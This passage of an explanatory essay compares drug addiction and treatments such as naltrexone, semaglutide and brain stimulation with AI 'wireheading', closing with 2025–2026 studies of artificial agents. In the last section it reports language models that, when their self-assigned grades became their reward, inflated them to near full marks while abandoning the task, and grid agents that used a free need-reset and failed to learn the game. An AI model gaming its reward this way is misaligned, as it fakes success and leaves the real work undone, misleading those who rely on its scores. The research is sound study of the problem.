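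Animals' choices between a drug and another reward also depend on the conditions. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an early experiment in which monkeys had to choose between cocaine and their only food. They took cocaine almost every time for eight days and lost 6 to 10% of their weight. This looks like the behavior of Rossi and Stutz's rats. But in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, 24 rats that had settled on a cocaine lever quickly changed their preference when the other lever began to deliver sweetened water. According to *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, experimenters can push such rats back toward the drug by changing the dose, the effort required or the delay.

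### Parkinson's patients who take too much

Some people become addicted to medication their doctors prescribed. In 2000, the London neurologist Gavin Giovannoni and his colleagues described 15 patients with Parkinson's disease who took far more of their dopamine medication than their movement symptoms required. Doctors now call this dopamine dysregulation syndrome, and estimates from specialist clinics suggest it affects around 3 or 4% of patients. Those with the syndrome ask for higher doses, hoard pills and resist any reduction, even when the extra medication makes them writhe uncontrollably. It happens mostly with levodopa and other fast-acting drugs.

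Parkinson's patients who take levodopa compulsively are close human equivalents of an agent that discovers how to trigger its own reward. They started the drug to be able to move, which served their other goals, and then began to take it for its own sake. Andrew Evans and his colleagues scanned some of them in 2006 and found that levodopa released more dopamine in the lower striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, than it did in other patients. The amount released was related to how much they wanted the drug but not to how much they liked it, which fits Berridge's theory of sensitised wanting. But more than nine in ten patients with the same supply of pills at home don't become compulsive users.

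Dopamine agonists can cause a different problem, compulsive behaviour. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues reported on 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. They found compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour, or binge eating, in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of those who weren't. This comparison can't prove that the drug is responsible, but the timing makes it very likely. Of 11 patients at the Mayo Clinic who became compulsive gamblers, seven did so within three months of starting an agonist or raising the dose. The other four had been on it for longer, and stopped gambling once they came off it.

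The gamblers take the pill as prescribed and don't crave it, and they often don't suspect that it is connected to their gambling. The patient who hoards levodopa is wireheading, because he acts on the reward signal directly. In the gambler's case, somebody else has in effect changed the reward function, or at least how strongly some of its rewards attract him, and he pursues the altered rewards in the ordinary way.

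This can happen without the drug adding any new desire. One possibility is that agonists make gains count for more while losses count the same as before. Let an evening at home be worth 5 to a man, with nothing to lose, and let an evening at the casino bring gains worth 8 and losses worth 6. If the drug multiplies all gains by m, then

home = 5m, casino = 8m − 6

Without the drug, m is 1, home is worth 5 and the casino is worth 2. Once m is greater than 2, the casino is worth more than home. The man still enjoys being at home, and enjoys the idea of it more than he used to, but he goes out every night. When he stops taking the drug, m goes back to 1 and he stays in.

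The numbers above are made up, but this kind of reversal has happened in real patients. In the study by Thobois and colleagues, all the patients' behavioural addictions disappeared after surgery and large cuts in medication. So a person can spend months pursuing something they never cared about before and then return to their old preferences within weeks, without recovering the savings they lost.

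### Brain disease or disordered choice?

Addiction researchers have argued for decades about whether people with addictions can choose not to use drugs. Nora Volkow, who led the US National Institute on Drug Abuse for over two decades, is the best-known defender of the view that addiction is a brain disease. In her account, repeated drug use weakens the reward circuit's response to everyday pleasures, strengthens its response to drug cues and stress, and impairs the prefrontal areas that people use to restrain themselves. Her scans show that addicted people have fewer dopamine receptors of one type in the striatum, and that this difference lasts for months after they stop using drugs. Addiction also runs in families, and relapse is common.

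Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain, but he doesn't think this makes their use compulsive, because everything people learn changes the brain. Addiction is partly heritable, but so are religious and political beliefs, which nobody calls involuntary. Brain-scan studies compare people who are already addicted with people who aren't, so they can't show that the brain differences cause the drug use.

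His positive evidence is about why people stop. They say they wanted to be better parents, make their own parents proud, avoid prison or stop wasting money. Marriage, education and income make recovery more likely. He says we wouldn't expect any of this with Alzheimer's disease.

Heyman also argues that addiction has a bad reputation because, until the 1970s, researchers mostly studied people in prison hospitals. These patients tended to be single and out of work, with long arrest records, and such people are the least likely to recover. Even among them, an outside threat seems to have helped. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* gives figures from 1943 for patients at the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. Six months after discharge, 13% of the voluntary patients were abstinent, compared with 27% of those on probation and 31% of those on parole.

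If addiction is a choice, Heyman has to explain why people keep making such a bad one. One of his answers is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that:

present value = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a father can either use cocaine tonight, worth 5 to him, or be in a fit state for his daughter's birthday tomorrow, worth 10. With k at 1.5 per day, the birthday is worth only 4 tonight, so he uses the cocaine. A week earlier, the cocaine was worth about 0.43 to him and the birthday 0.77, and he sincerely promised to stay sober. The sorting machine's discount factor of 0.9 can't produce this kind of reversal, because it shrinks both rewards by the same proportion for each day of waiting. The woman with the dial, who begged her family to limit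 her access and then demanded the stimulator back, behaved much as this formula predicts.

Heyman's argument is weakest on the brain. In 2013 he wrote that no published study had shown that a drug-induced brain change causes compulsive use. The Geneva experiments have since come close to showing this, because changing the strength of one brain connection made mice persist or give up. The mice were working for light instead of a drug, and nobody has done the same experiment in people, but it is no longer reasonable to suppose that these brain changes don't matter.

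Volkow's side has more trouble explaining the soldiers and the vouchers. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes it as puzzling to call drug use compulsive when users adjust it so readily to circumstances. Supporters of the disease view can reply that addiction weakens the ability to resist without removing it, just as a person with a bad leg can walk further given a good enough reason. That reply is sensible, but it gives up the idea that addicted people simply can't help using drugs.

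The biology doesn't clearly favour either side. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts two kinds of evidence. The mice that stimulate their own dopamine cells seem to persist because a decision-making area of the brain has gained influence. Other studies of animals and people suggest that the cortex loses control and habit takes over. If the first explanation is right, a compulsive user is still pursuing a goal, but too strongly.

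### Erased, outcompeted or suspended

Addiction could affect a mother's wish to raise her children well in three ways. The wish could be erased, so that she would feel nothing for them even if drugs no longer existed. It could be outcompeted, so that it still influences her but loses to the drug. Or it could be suspended, so that it has no influence during a craving or a high and then comes back as strong as before.

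Most of the evidence suggests that addiction outweighs a person's earlier goals without erasing them. Users give up doses for money and quit for the sake of their families, which they couldn't do if those goals were gone. Many also want to stop while they are still using. Some recognize that they have a problem but still want the drug more. Among Americans in the 2025 survey who thought they needed treatment and didn't get it, 68% said one reason was that they weren't ready to stop or cut back.

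Addiction probably also suspends goals for short periods, as we would expect if cues set off cravings that last minutes or hours. The father who misses his daughter's birthday will be ashamed the next day, which shows that he still has the goal he failed to act on and hasn't decided that she matters less.

These cases are weaker evidence against erasure than they seem. People who quit for their children are the ones whose love for their children survived, and we hear much less from those who never quit. Some may also have quit because they were tired or ill and given a more respectable reason afterwards. A goal can also be lost without any damage to the brain. A man who has used heroin for fifteen years may still want his old life but be unable to return to it because his wife has remarried and his trade has disappeared. But no study has yet shown that a drug directly removes a person's earlier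 goals, and the constant rate of recovery is evidence against it.

Redirection describes a minority of users, usually for some years rather than permanently. Goal retention better describes most people who try a drug, including many who keep using it at weekends.

Hardly any people with addictions fit the idleness prediction. In 1969, the anthropologist Edward Preble and the economist John Casey described heroin users in New York who were in a hurry all day. They had to find something to steal or sell, get a fair price for it, avoid the police and find a dealer with good heroin. They may have nodded off after a dose, but they needed another within hours. Bach's AI doesn't have to keep seeking its next dose because its reward never runs out.

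An unlimited supply might not make much difference. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever to activate their dopamine cells with light. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice didn't. When the experimenters changed the number of presses needed for each flash, the mice changed their pace to match. They seemed to be trying to keep the flashes coming at a steady rate, and doing so kept them busy.

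## Why people choose treatments that weaken a reward

Some people addicted to heroin ask a doctor for a drug that blocks its effects, or for an operation to reduce their craving. Goal retention predicts such requests, just as it predicts that the sorting machine would give up some of its output to get rid of its button. So it matters who asks for these treatments and what they will put up with to stay on them.

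The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the wish behind such a request in a 1971 article. People desire things, such as heroin, but they also have what Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as the wish to stop wanting heroin. He imagined an unwilling addict, who hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, and a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. A third character, the wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

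Goal retention fits the unwilling addict, and redirection fits the willing addict, who would protect his desire for the drug if he could. The wanton would never ask for treatment to change what he wants, though he might take a drug if someone handed it to him.

### Blocking the reward or adding a penalty

Naltrexone, which blocks the effects of heroin, also weakens the reward from alcohol. According to *A Review of the Characteristics of Clinical Trials and Potential Medications*, drinking releases the brain's own opioids, which help raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and naltrexone interferes with this process. In 1994, *Naltrexone and the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* suggested that the drug might also break a cycle in which each drink increases the craving for the next.

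Naltrexone blocks heroin's rewarding effects, but Howard, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging neuromodulation treatments for opioid and stimulant use disorders*, note that it doesn't seem to reduce craving for opioids directly. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to be free of the craving itself, might hope for more than this.

The learning equation may explain why the temptation can last. Suppose heroin has a learned value of 8 for a man, and naltrexone cuts the reward from it to 0. With α at 0.5, the value falls to 4 after one blocked injection, 2 after the second and 1 after the third. But if he takes naltrexone and doesn't inject heroin, he never experiences the missing reward, so the value is still 8 when he stops taking the tablets.

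Disulfiram works differently. It blocks an enzyme that clears acetaldehyde, a toxic product of alcohol, so a drink soon makes the person flushed and sick. People who take it choose to make drinking unpleasant for themselves, and the treatment works best when the prospect of getting sick keeps them from drinking at all.

If disulfiram works through fear of the reaction it causes with alcohol, it is hard to test, because patients on a placebo who think they may be taking it are afraid to drink too. In 1986, Richard Fuller and his colleagues reported on 605 American veterans who received a full dose, a dose too small to cause a reaction, or none. About as many men stayed sober for the whole year in each group. Among those who drank and kept all their appointments, men on the full dose drank on 49 days, compared with 75 on the tiny dose and 87 on none. When Marilyn Skinner and her colleagues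 pooled 22 trials in 2014, disulfiram had a fairly large effect in trials where patients knew what they were taking, and none in blinded trials. This fits the fear explanation, but patients who know they are taking a real drug may also try harder, or report less drinking than they do.

### Choosing before the temptation arrives

The psychiatrist George Ainslie uses hyperbolic discounting to explain why people would choose a treatment that weakens a reward. Hyperbolic discounting makes people's preferences reverse as a temptation gets close. Someone who can foresee the reversal has a reason to act early and limit their own later choices.

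Even some pigeons can learn to remove a temptation in advance. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a little food immediately or wait a few seconds for more. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key that lit up earlier and, if pecked, kept the key for immediate food from appearing. Three of his ten pigeons consistently pecked the added key, and they left it alone when it no longer had that effect.

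Timing matters a lot for the father who missed his daughter's birthday. Suppose his drug is heroin, which will be worth 5 to him when he takes it tonight, and the birthday will be worth 10 when it comes tomorrow. With the same formula and k still at 1.5 per day, his preference reverses eight hours before he would take the heroin. Twelve hours before, the birthday is worth about 3.1 to him and the heroin 2.9, so he takes a naltrexone tablet, which blocks heroin's effects for about a day. If he puts off the tablet until six hours before, the heroin is worth 3.6 and the birthday 3.5, so he doesn't take it.

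He also has to make this decision every day. An injection of naltrexone lasts about a month, and an implant under the skin can last several months. *Factors associated with the percentage of individuals who initiate and discontinue naltrexone*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled studies of people who took the drug for opioid addiction and estimated how many had stopped.

| Form of naltrexone | Stopped by 1 month | Stopped by 3 months | Stopped by 6 months |
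|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 50.0% | 61.3% | 71.0% |
| Long-acting injection | 26.1% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Implant | 7.8% | 30.0% | 76.1% |

Half the people on tablets stop within a month, which would take only about a 2.3% chance of stopping each day. Injections and implants do much better at first, as Ainslie's account predicts, but much of their advantage disappears when people have to come back for another dose. The six-month figure for implants could be anywhere from 48 to 96%. The studies also differed widely, and people who agree to an implant may be more determined to begin with.

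*Naltrexone Implant for Opioid Use Disorder* explains that naltrexone tablets are easy to give up because they don't relieve withdrawal and stopping them has no ill effects. Many patients skip them to use opioids again. It is a little harder to skip disulfiram in order to drink, because alcohol can still cause a reaction up to two weeks after the last tablet.

Stopping treatment doesn't prove that someone has abandoned their goal. The woman who asked for limits on her stimulator later demanded it back, and a man who skips his tablets may be just as divided. He may also have felt sick, run out of money or decided that he could manage alone, as many people do. But a goal that someone protects for only three weeks is much weaker than the one in Omohundro's argument.

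Another problem with holding someone to their choice is that the treatment blocks only one reward. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* summarises trials in which people with naltrexone implants used fewer opioids than people on tablets or a placebo, but reported using more of other drugs than people on tablets. Some of those with implants may have wanted to give up heroin but still get high.

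### Semaglutide and alcohol

Semaglutide, a widely used drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. GLP-1 also acts on parts of the brain involved in reward. Researchers began considering semaglutide as a treatment for drinking after patients on drugs of this type unexpectedly lost some interest in alcohol.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, deliberately recruited 48 people who had the disorder but weren't trying to drink less. For nine weeks, half received low doses of semaglutide and half a placebo. Near the end, each volunteer was given their favourite drink in a laboratory and could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes to start drinking. They then had two hours to drink as they liked. Among the 25 with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less than those on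 placebo. Outside the laboratory, people on semaglutide also craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Semaglutide Reduces Cravings in Adults with Alcohol Use Disorder* quotes the researchers as saying that the reductions it reports happened "absent volitional attempts to reduce drinking". So weakening a reward can change what people do even if they have no goal that the change serves. It would work even on Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The trial is good evidence that the drug works, but to learn about goal retention we have to look at people who took it because they wanted to drink less.

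In a Danish trial, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) recruited 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking, and offered them all therapy. A nurse gave the weekly injections while the patients wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones, so that they couldn't recognise the click of the semaglutide pen. At the start they drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. Over 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on the placebo. After adjustment for how much people drank at the start, semaglutide reduced heavy drinking days by 13.7 points more than the placebo did, or about four days a month. A blood marker of alcohol use also fell, but only in the semaglutide group. For comparison, Klausen and colleagues cite an analysis in which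 monthly naltrexone injections prevented about 1.2 heavy drinking days a month, though in different patients.

Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, yet only six people on semaglutide left the trial early, compared with 14 on the placebo. Five of those 14 left because they had been prescribed semaglutide elsewhere. They may have guessed that they were on the placebo and sought the real drug, as an agent determined to weaken a reward would. But they all had obesity too, so they may have been more interested in losing weight.

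Nausea might also explain part of the benefit, since few people want a drink when they feel sick. The patients on semaglutide who lost the most weight tended to cut their heavy drinking the most. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, say nobody yet knows how much of the effect comes from changes in reward and how much from fullness, sickness or weight loss. They call the drug a brake on heavy drinking rather than a switch that produces abstinence, and note that no trial has shown that the benefit lasts after people stop taking it.

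A daily semaglutide tablet also seems to help. Kelley (2026), in *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*, describes an eight-week Colorado trial with 50 adults. Those on the drug had fewer heavy drinking days and less craving. They also used cannabis on fewer days, so they don't seem to have switched to it from alcohol. But the tablets didn't significantly reduce the trial's main measure, which was craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory. Another drug of this type, exenatide, didn't reduce heavy drinking overall in an earlier trial reviewed in *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*, so these drugs may not all work equally well.

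### Operations on the nucleus accumbens

A few people with severe addictions have gone much further and let surgeons operate on their reward circuit. The idea of treating addiction with deep brain stimulation came from a patient who received it for anxiety. His anxiety didn't improve, but his alcohol dependence did. *Rewiring reward in addiction* (Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies that followed, along with operations that destroy part of the nucleus accumbens. A newer method, low-intensity focused ultrasound, sends sound waves through the skull to the nucleus accumbens without surgery, and is meant to change the cells' activity without killing them.

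| Treatment | Patients | Result | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation, alcohol | 12 | Days without alcohol rose from 28% to 74% after 18 months | 38 adverse events in six months, including hospital stays after relapses |
| Stimulation, opioids and other drugs | 4 | Two abstinent, one using less, one had the device removed | None serious |
| Ultrasound, opioids | 8 | Five abstinent after 90 days | None serious |
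| Lesions, alcohol | 12 | Three relapsed within 6 to 27 months | One temporary loss of smell |
| Lesions, opioids, first series | 28 | About 58% relapsed after more than six months | Temporary memory loss in four, personality change in two |
| Lesions, heroin, later series | 78 | 54% abstinent after four years | Psychological effects in 18 of 74, mostly temporary |

Only the first of these studies compared real treatment with a sham. All 12 patients had electrodes, but half had to wait six months before the doctors switched them on. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the main outcome, how soon they first drank, but patients with the current on had more days without alcohol and less craving. Everything else in the table could partly reflect patients' hope, close attention from doctors, or differences between patients who volunteer for brain surgery and those who don't.

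Stimulation doesn't always weaken reward. In the alcohol trial, patients with the current on had less anhedonia, so they seem to have enjoyed other things more. When surgeons in China briefly stimulated the nucleus accumbens and amygdala of heroin users during operations, some felt a euphoria like heroin's. One Dutch patient cut his heroin from 0.5 to 0.1 grams a day with the current at the upper contacts of his electrodes, but used more with it at other contacts. In rats dependent on alcohol, stimulation made relapse drinking worse. Patients who ask for this operation want to stop craving, which comes closer to Frankfurt's second-order desire than taking naltrexone does. But their doctors can't promise that the current will reduce craving rather than increase it.

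If Ainslie is right, stimulation could also help by making people more patient. Peisker, Schüller and colleagues (2018), in *Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation in Patients with Substance Use Disorders*, asked nine patients to choose repeatedly between €20 now and a larger sum later. Their choices were much the same with the stimulator on as after 24 hours with it off. Stimulation may not affect patience, or its effect may take longer than a day to wear off. The more careful gambling that Heldmann and colleagues saw in one man nearly vanished when they repeated the test four months later.

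In a group of eight heroin users, five stayed off the drug for more than three years with the stimulator on. Two other cases suggest that some people don't need the altered reward permanently. One man stayed off heroin for three and a half years after his stimulation stopped, and a patient in a separate case report got through nine months of sham stimulation and later had the device removed. The stimulation may have given them time to build a life that supported their recovery, or they might have recovered anyway.

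Other patients did badly. *A systematic review of deep brain stimulation for substance use disorders* mentions a fatal overdose and relapses in patients whose electrodes turned out to be in the wrong place.

A lesion commits a person more firmly than any implant, because no one can reverse it. *Neurosurgical treatment for addiction* reports that surgeons in Xi'an began making lesions to treat addiction in 2000, after experiments on rats and monkeys. Yet nearly half of the patients in the later series weren't abstinent after four years. The rate of abstinence ranged from 29 to 76% depending on where and how the surgeons made the lesion, so poor placement may explain some of the failures. Still, destroying part of the reward circuit doesn't guarantee that someone will keep their resolution to quit.

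### The cost to ordinary pleasures

Someone who takes naltrexone to weaken the reward from heroin may lose other pleasures too, because the brain uses its own opioids for many of them. Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017), in *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, gave volunteers naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another, and played them music. Their positive and negative emotions were both weaker on naltrexone. The drug can also make rich food less rewarding and more off-putting, according to *The effectiveness of naltrexone combined with current smoking cessation medication*.

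*Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018) found that naloxone, a drug related to naltrexone, made erotic pictures less pleasant to look at. Naloxone reduced activity in the reward circuit when a picture appeared, but not while people were waiting for it. In Berridge's terms, the drug seems to reduce liking more than wanting, which may be one reason people on naltrexone can still crave heroin.

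These experiments tested brief effects, and a patient who takes naltrexone for a year might adapt. Semaglutide has a more obvious drawback, because about a quarter of the people taking it in the Danish trial developed an aversion to some food. The semaglutide group still rated their psychological health slightly better than the placebo group did, but their overall quality of life was no different.

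Lesions may not dull pleasure in general either. A follow-up of Chinese patients who had recovered from heroin addiction found that their appetite and sex drive had increased. Heroin suppresses both, so the increase may have come from giving up the drug rather than from the operation.

People who choose these treatments usually risk some ordinary enjoyment to gain control over one reward. For someone trying to keep a family together, enjoying music less is a small loss. This fits Byrnes's view that people protect some of their wants much more than others.

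### Pressure, selection and relief

Many patients don't choose freely. *Pharmacological and Behavioral Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that people stay on naltrexone injections longer if stopping has clear consequences, such as losing a professional licence or getting into trouble with the courts. In ordinary clinics, most patients get only one or two injections. Families also apply pressure, and a man who takes his tablet while his wife watches may be protecting his marriage or avoiding a row.

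Pressure to accept treatment often relies on a goal the person already has, so it doesn't rule out goal retention. A nurse who accepts injections to keep her licence presumably cares about her work. The threat of prison is harder to interpret, because someone who wanted only heroin would also have good reason to avoid prison. The clearest cases would be people who keep coming for injections when nobody is checking, but figures from ordinary clinics suggest they are a minority.

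People who seek treatment are also unusual. Hendershot and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of Americans with alcohol use disorder report treatment in the past year, and fewer than 2% take medication for it. The other 98% may not have the same second-order desires, but we can't infer that from their not taking medication, because many have never heard of the drugs or are ashamed to ask, and others cut down by themselves.

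Some patients may only want relief from craving and withdrawal, without having any further goal to protect. Opioid users' choices offer some support for this. Methadone relieves craving and withdrawal by activating the same receptors that naltrexone blocks. *The effects of naltrexone on retention in treatment and being opioid-free* cites an analysis in which naltrexone kept people in treatment only 0.59 times as often as methadone. Most people seem to prefer satisfying the need safely to blocking it, though many use the stability that methadone gives them to hold down a job.

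Some people drink alcohol for relief too. The researchers in the Colorado trial warned that semaglutide might not work as well for people who drink for "relief" instead of "reward", according to Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption*. If a woman drinks to calm her anxiety, weakening the pleasure she gets from wine doesn't remove her reason for drinking.

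Ainslie's own theory can explain self-binding without any goals beyond reward, which raises a more basic doubt. A person who expects ten sober years to feel better than ten years on heroin has a reason to take naltrexone even if they care only about feeling good. To rule this out, we would need to find people who chose the treatment while expecting to feel worse for the rest of their lives, perhaps for a child's sake. Patients in the trials weren't asked what they expected or why they came.

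Still, goal retention should be hardest for these patients. They have already had the reward, often for years, and Byrnes thought that someone addicted to an electrode might be horrified at the idea of giving it up. Yet some people who know what heroin feels like volunteer for an injection that blocks that feeling for a month, and about half are still having the injections after three months. That is hard to explain if strong reward always replaces what a person cared about before. But these people protect their goals most reliably when they can decide well before the next dose and can't easily change their minds, whereas Omohundro's agent would protect its goals at every opportunity.

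## Experiments on artificial agents that can change their own reward

Researchers can let an artificial agent change its own reward in one run, prevent it from doing so in the next, and keep everything else the same, which no doctor can do with a patient. They also choose the agent's task, so they don't have to infer its earlier goals from a remark about a job or a marriage, as they might with a patient. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran experiments of this kind on agents in simple computer games and on language models, the programs behind chatbots.

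### Access during training and after it

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In reinforcement training, the model produces an answer, a program scores it, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the model happens to produce output that raises the score directly, training makes similar output more likely, with or without any understanding on the model's part.

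Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed. If someone then gives the model a tool for altering its internal state, whether it uses the tool depends on its existing tendencies. Using it may affect the rest of that conversation but not the next one.

In the invented example of the woman and the electrode, one try changed her choice because her learning rate, α, was 0.5. If α had been 0, she could have used the electrode every night without valuing it any more the next day. A model with fixed weights is in roughly the same position, although it can still learn from earlier parts of the same conversation. We should therefore expect more redirection in agents that have access to their reward during training than in those that get it afterwards.

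### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use models' judgements of their own answers in training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when the grade a model gives its own answer becomes its reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

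Each model trained under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still came from the outside score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from using the model's grade as the reward.

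When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. (Accuracy here measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so 0.20 is not as poor as it sounds.)

Some of this was ordinary overconfidence. In the selfgrade condition, the models' grades for their summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, but they also exceeded it by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating them gained nothing. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, models in the honest condition hardly overrated themselves.

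Africa and Ting also prove that an agent maximising this reward should always give itself full marks. If its honest grade would be 0.2, it loses 0.8 in reward each time it reports that grade, and nothing it could earn later makes up for the loss. A model can still write a good answer before giving itself a top grade. Mistral got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades.

Llama mostly stopped doing its tasks, perhaps because training adjusted the answer and the grade together. If a bad summary happened to come before a high grade, training made both more likely, and the reward did not depend on the summary's quality.

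Llama's results favour redirection over goal retention, because it got its reward from the grade and stopped doing the work. But they don't show that Llama was aiming at reward. As Turner argued about the rubbish-collecting robot, training strengthens whatever came before a reward, so a model that didn't know where its reward came from could have learned the same behaviour. Nobody threatened to take the grading away, so we can't tell whether these models would have protected it.

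### An agent that can reset its own needs

A self-grading model can collect a high reward on every answer throughout training. A reward that works like hunger might be safer, because an agent gains nothing more once its needs are satisfied. Metoyer (2026) tested this idea in two small computer games in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. In the main game, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns a reward close to 1 for getting there quickly and nothing if it fails.

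The agent also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 in every episode, grew a little at every step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The sum of the squares of the three needs is the agent's drive, D, which started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent earned the amount by which its drive fell, or lost the amount by which it rose:

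reward for relief = D before the step − D after it

Over an episode of T steps, all the values in the middle cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Drive can't fall below 0, so the agent can't earn more than a net 0.75 from relief in an episode. If its drive goes from 0.75 to 0.2, back up to 0.5 and then down to 0, it earns 0.55, loses 0.3 and earns 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Any extra relief only offsets what it lost while its needs were growing back. Discounting doesn't raise the cap, because each loss comes before the relief that offsets it and is therefore discounted less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same three steps are worth 0.685.

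In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earned the full 0.75, and using it again immediately earned nothing. In all 200 sampled layouts of each game, Metoyer found that some route to the goal earned more than 0.75, the most an agent could earn without solving the task. A perfect planner with the reset available would use it once or twice and still reach the goal, for a discounted total of at least 1.46.

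Agents did much worse with the reset than without it. Each run trained an agent for two million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In the main game, agents learned to solve the game in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 runs without it from the same random starting points. In the other game, they solved it in none of the 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it.

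The needs alone didn't stop agents from solving the main game. In one setting, 11 of 20 agents solved it with only the task reward, and all 20 solved it when they also had needs. Only one solved it when they had both needs and the reset.

Bach's description of an AI that is content and no longer works fits these agents poorly. They chose among their seven actions almost at random. An agent acting completely at random would use the reset on about 14% of steps. The trained agents used it on 6 to 10% of steps when their needs grew at the slower of two rates, and on 19 to 27% at the faster rate. They usually picked up the key and then wandered until time ran out.

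In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically early and apparently by chance. Of the 77 that went on to fail, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before their performance declined. The other 70 never learned the task, so they had no earlier goal for the reset to displace.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent pressing at random would use the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low and earn it most of the available relief. The trained agents collected 93 to 96% of the cap. An untrained agent gets relief constantly but rarely reaches the goal, so the larger reward for reaching it may have little effect on training.

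This experiment gives only limited support to redirection and idleness, because the agents neither focused only on the button nor became idle after using it. But it does reveal a gap in the theory, since Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show what an agent has reason to do, not whether it will learn to do it. These agents had every reason to reach the goal, but an easy reward can stop an agent from learning about a better one.

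### Charging for each reset

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each use of the reset. The table shows 20 runs at each penalty level, all with needs growing at the slower rate.

| Charge per reset | Runs that solved the task | Typical resets per episode | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 27 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 22 steps |

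The penalty of 0.1 per press worked better than Metoyer had predicted in the registered forecast, which was that only 3 of the 20 agents would solve the task. The result is less surprising in hindsight, because an agent that presses 91 times in an episode loses about 9, far more than the 0.75 it can gain, so training strongly discourages random pressing. With a penalty of 0.01, the same agent loses about 0.9, and one that presses 27 times loses only 0.27.

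Many of the mice in Geneva kept pressing for light despite shocks, while a penalty of 0.1 for resetting was enough for all of these agents to learn the task. But the agents faced the penalty from the start of training, whereas the mice had learned to press before the shocks began. A closer comparison would first train agents without a penalty for resetting, then introduce one.

Agents could also get stuck without a reset. When their needs grew quickly, some kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved one need. At one fast rate, 18 of 20 agents did this. At an even faster rate, agents that did this lost more than they gained, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. This wasn't wireheading, because they were exploiting an ordinary event in the game. In the other game, only one of 80 agents was still picking up the key repeatedly by the end of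 training, and it solved the task anyway.

Metoyer tested only two games and one learning method, and 9 of the 23 preregistered hypotheses failed. An agent that explored differently might have learned to reach the goal despite a free reset.

### Models with 40 tools for changing their own state

In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, let two language models that had already finished training, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B, alter their own internal states with 40 tools. The effects had names such as "focused", "blissful", "melancholic" and "caffeine".

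To build each tool, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it read roughly 150 stories told by a narrator in the relevant state, then subtracted its average activity for neutral stories. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it works pushes it toward that state, a method called steering. The tools gave each model control over its state but not its reward, because the models weren't in training and received no reward.

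When the experimenters told the models to explore the tools freely, both most often chose "creative", "focused" and "curious". In early versions, models often steered themselves so strongly that they could no longer call the tool that cleared the effects. Black and Bloom had to add a monitor that stepped in when a model's writing broke down. This roughly resembles Byrnes's suggestion that a flood of dopamine can disrupt thinking, except that the steering itself damaged the model's output and no reward was involved.

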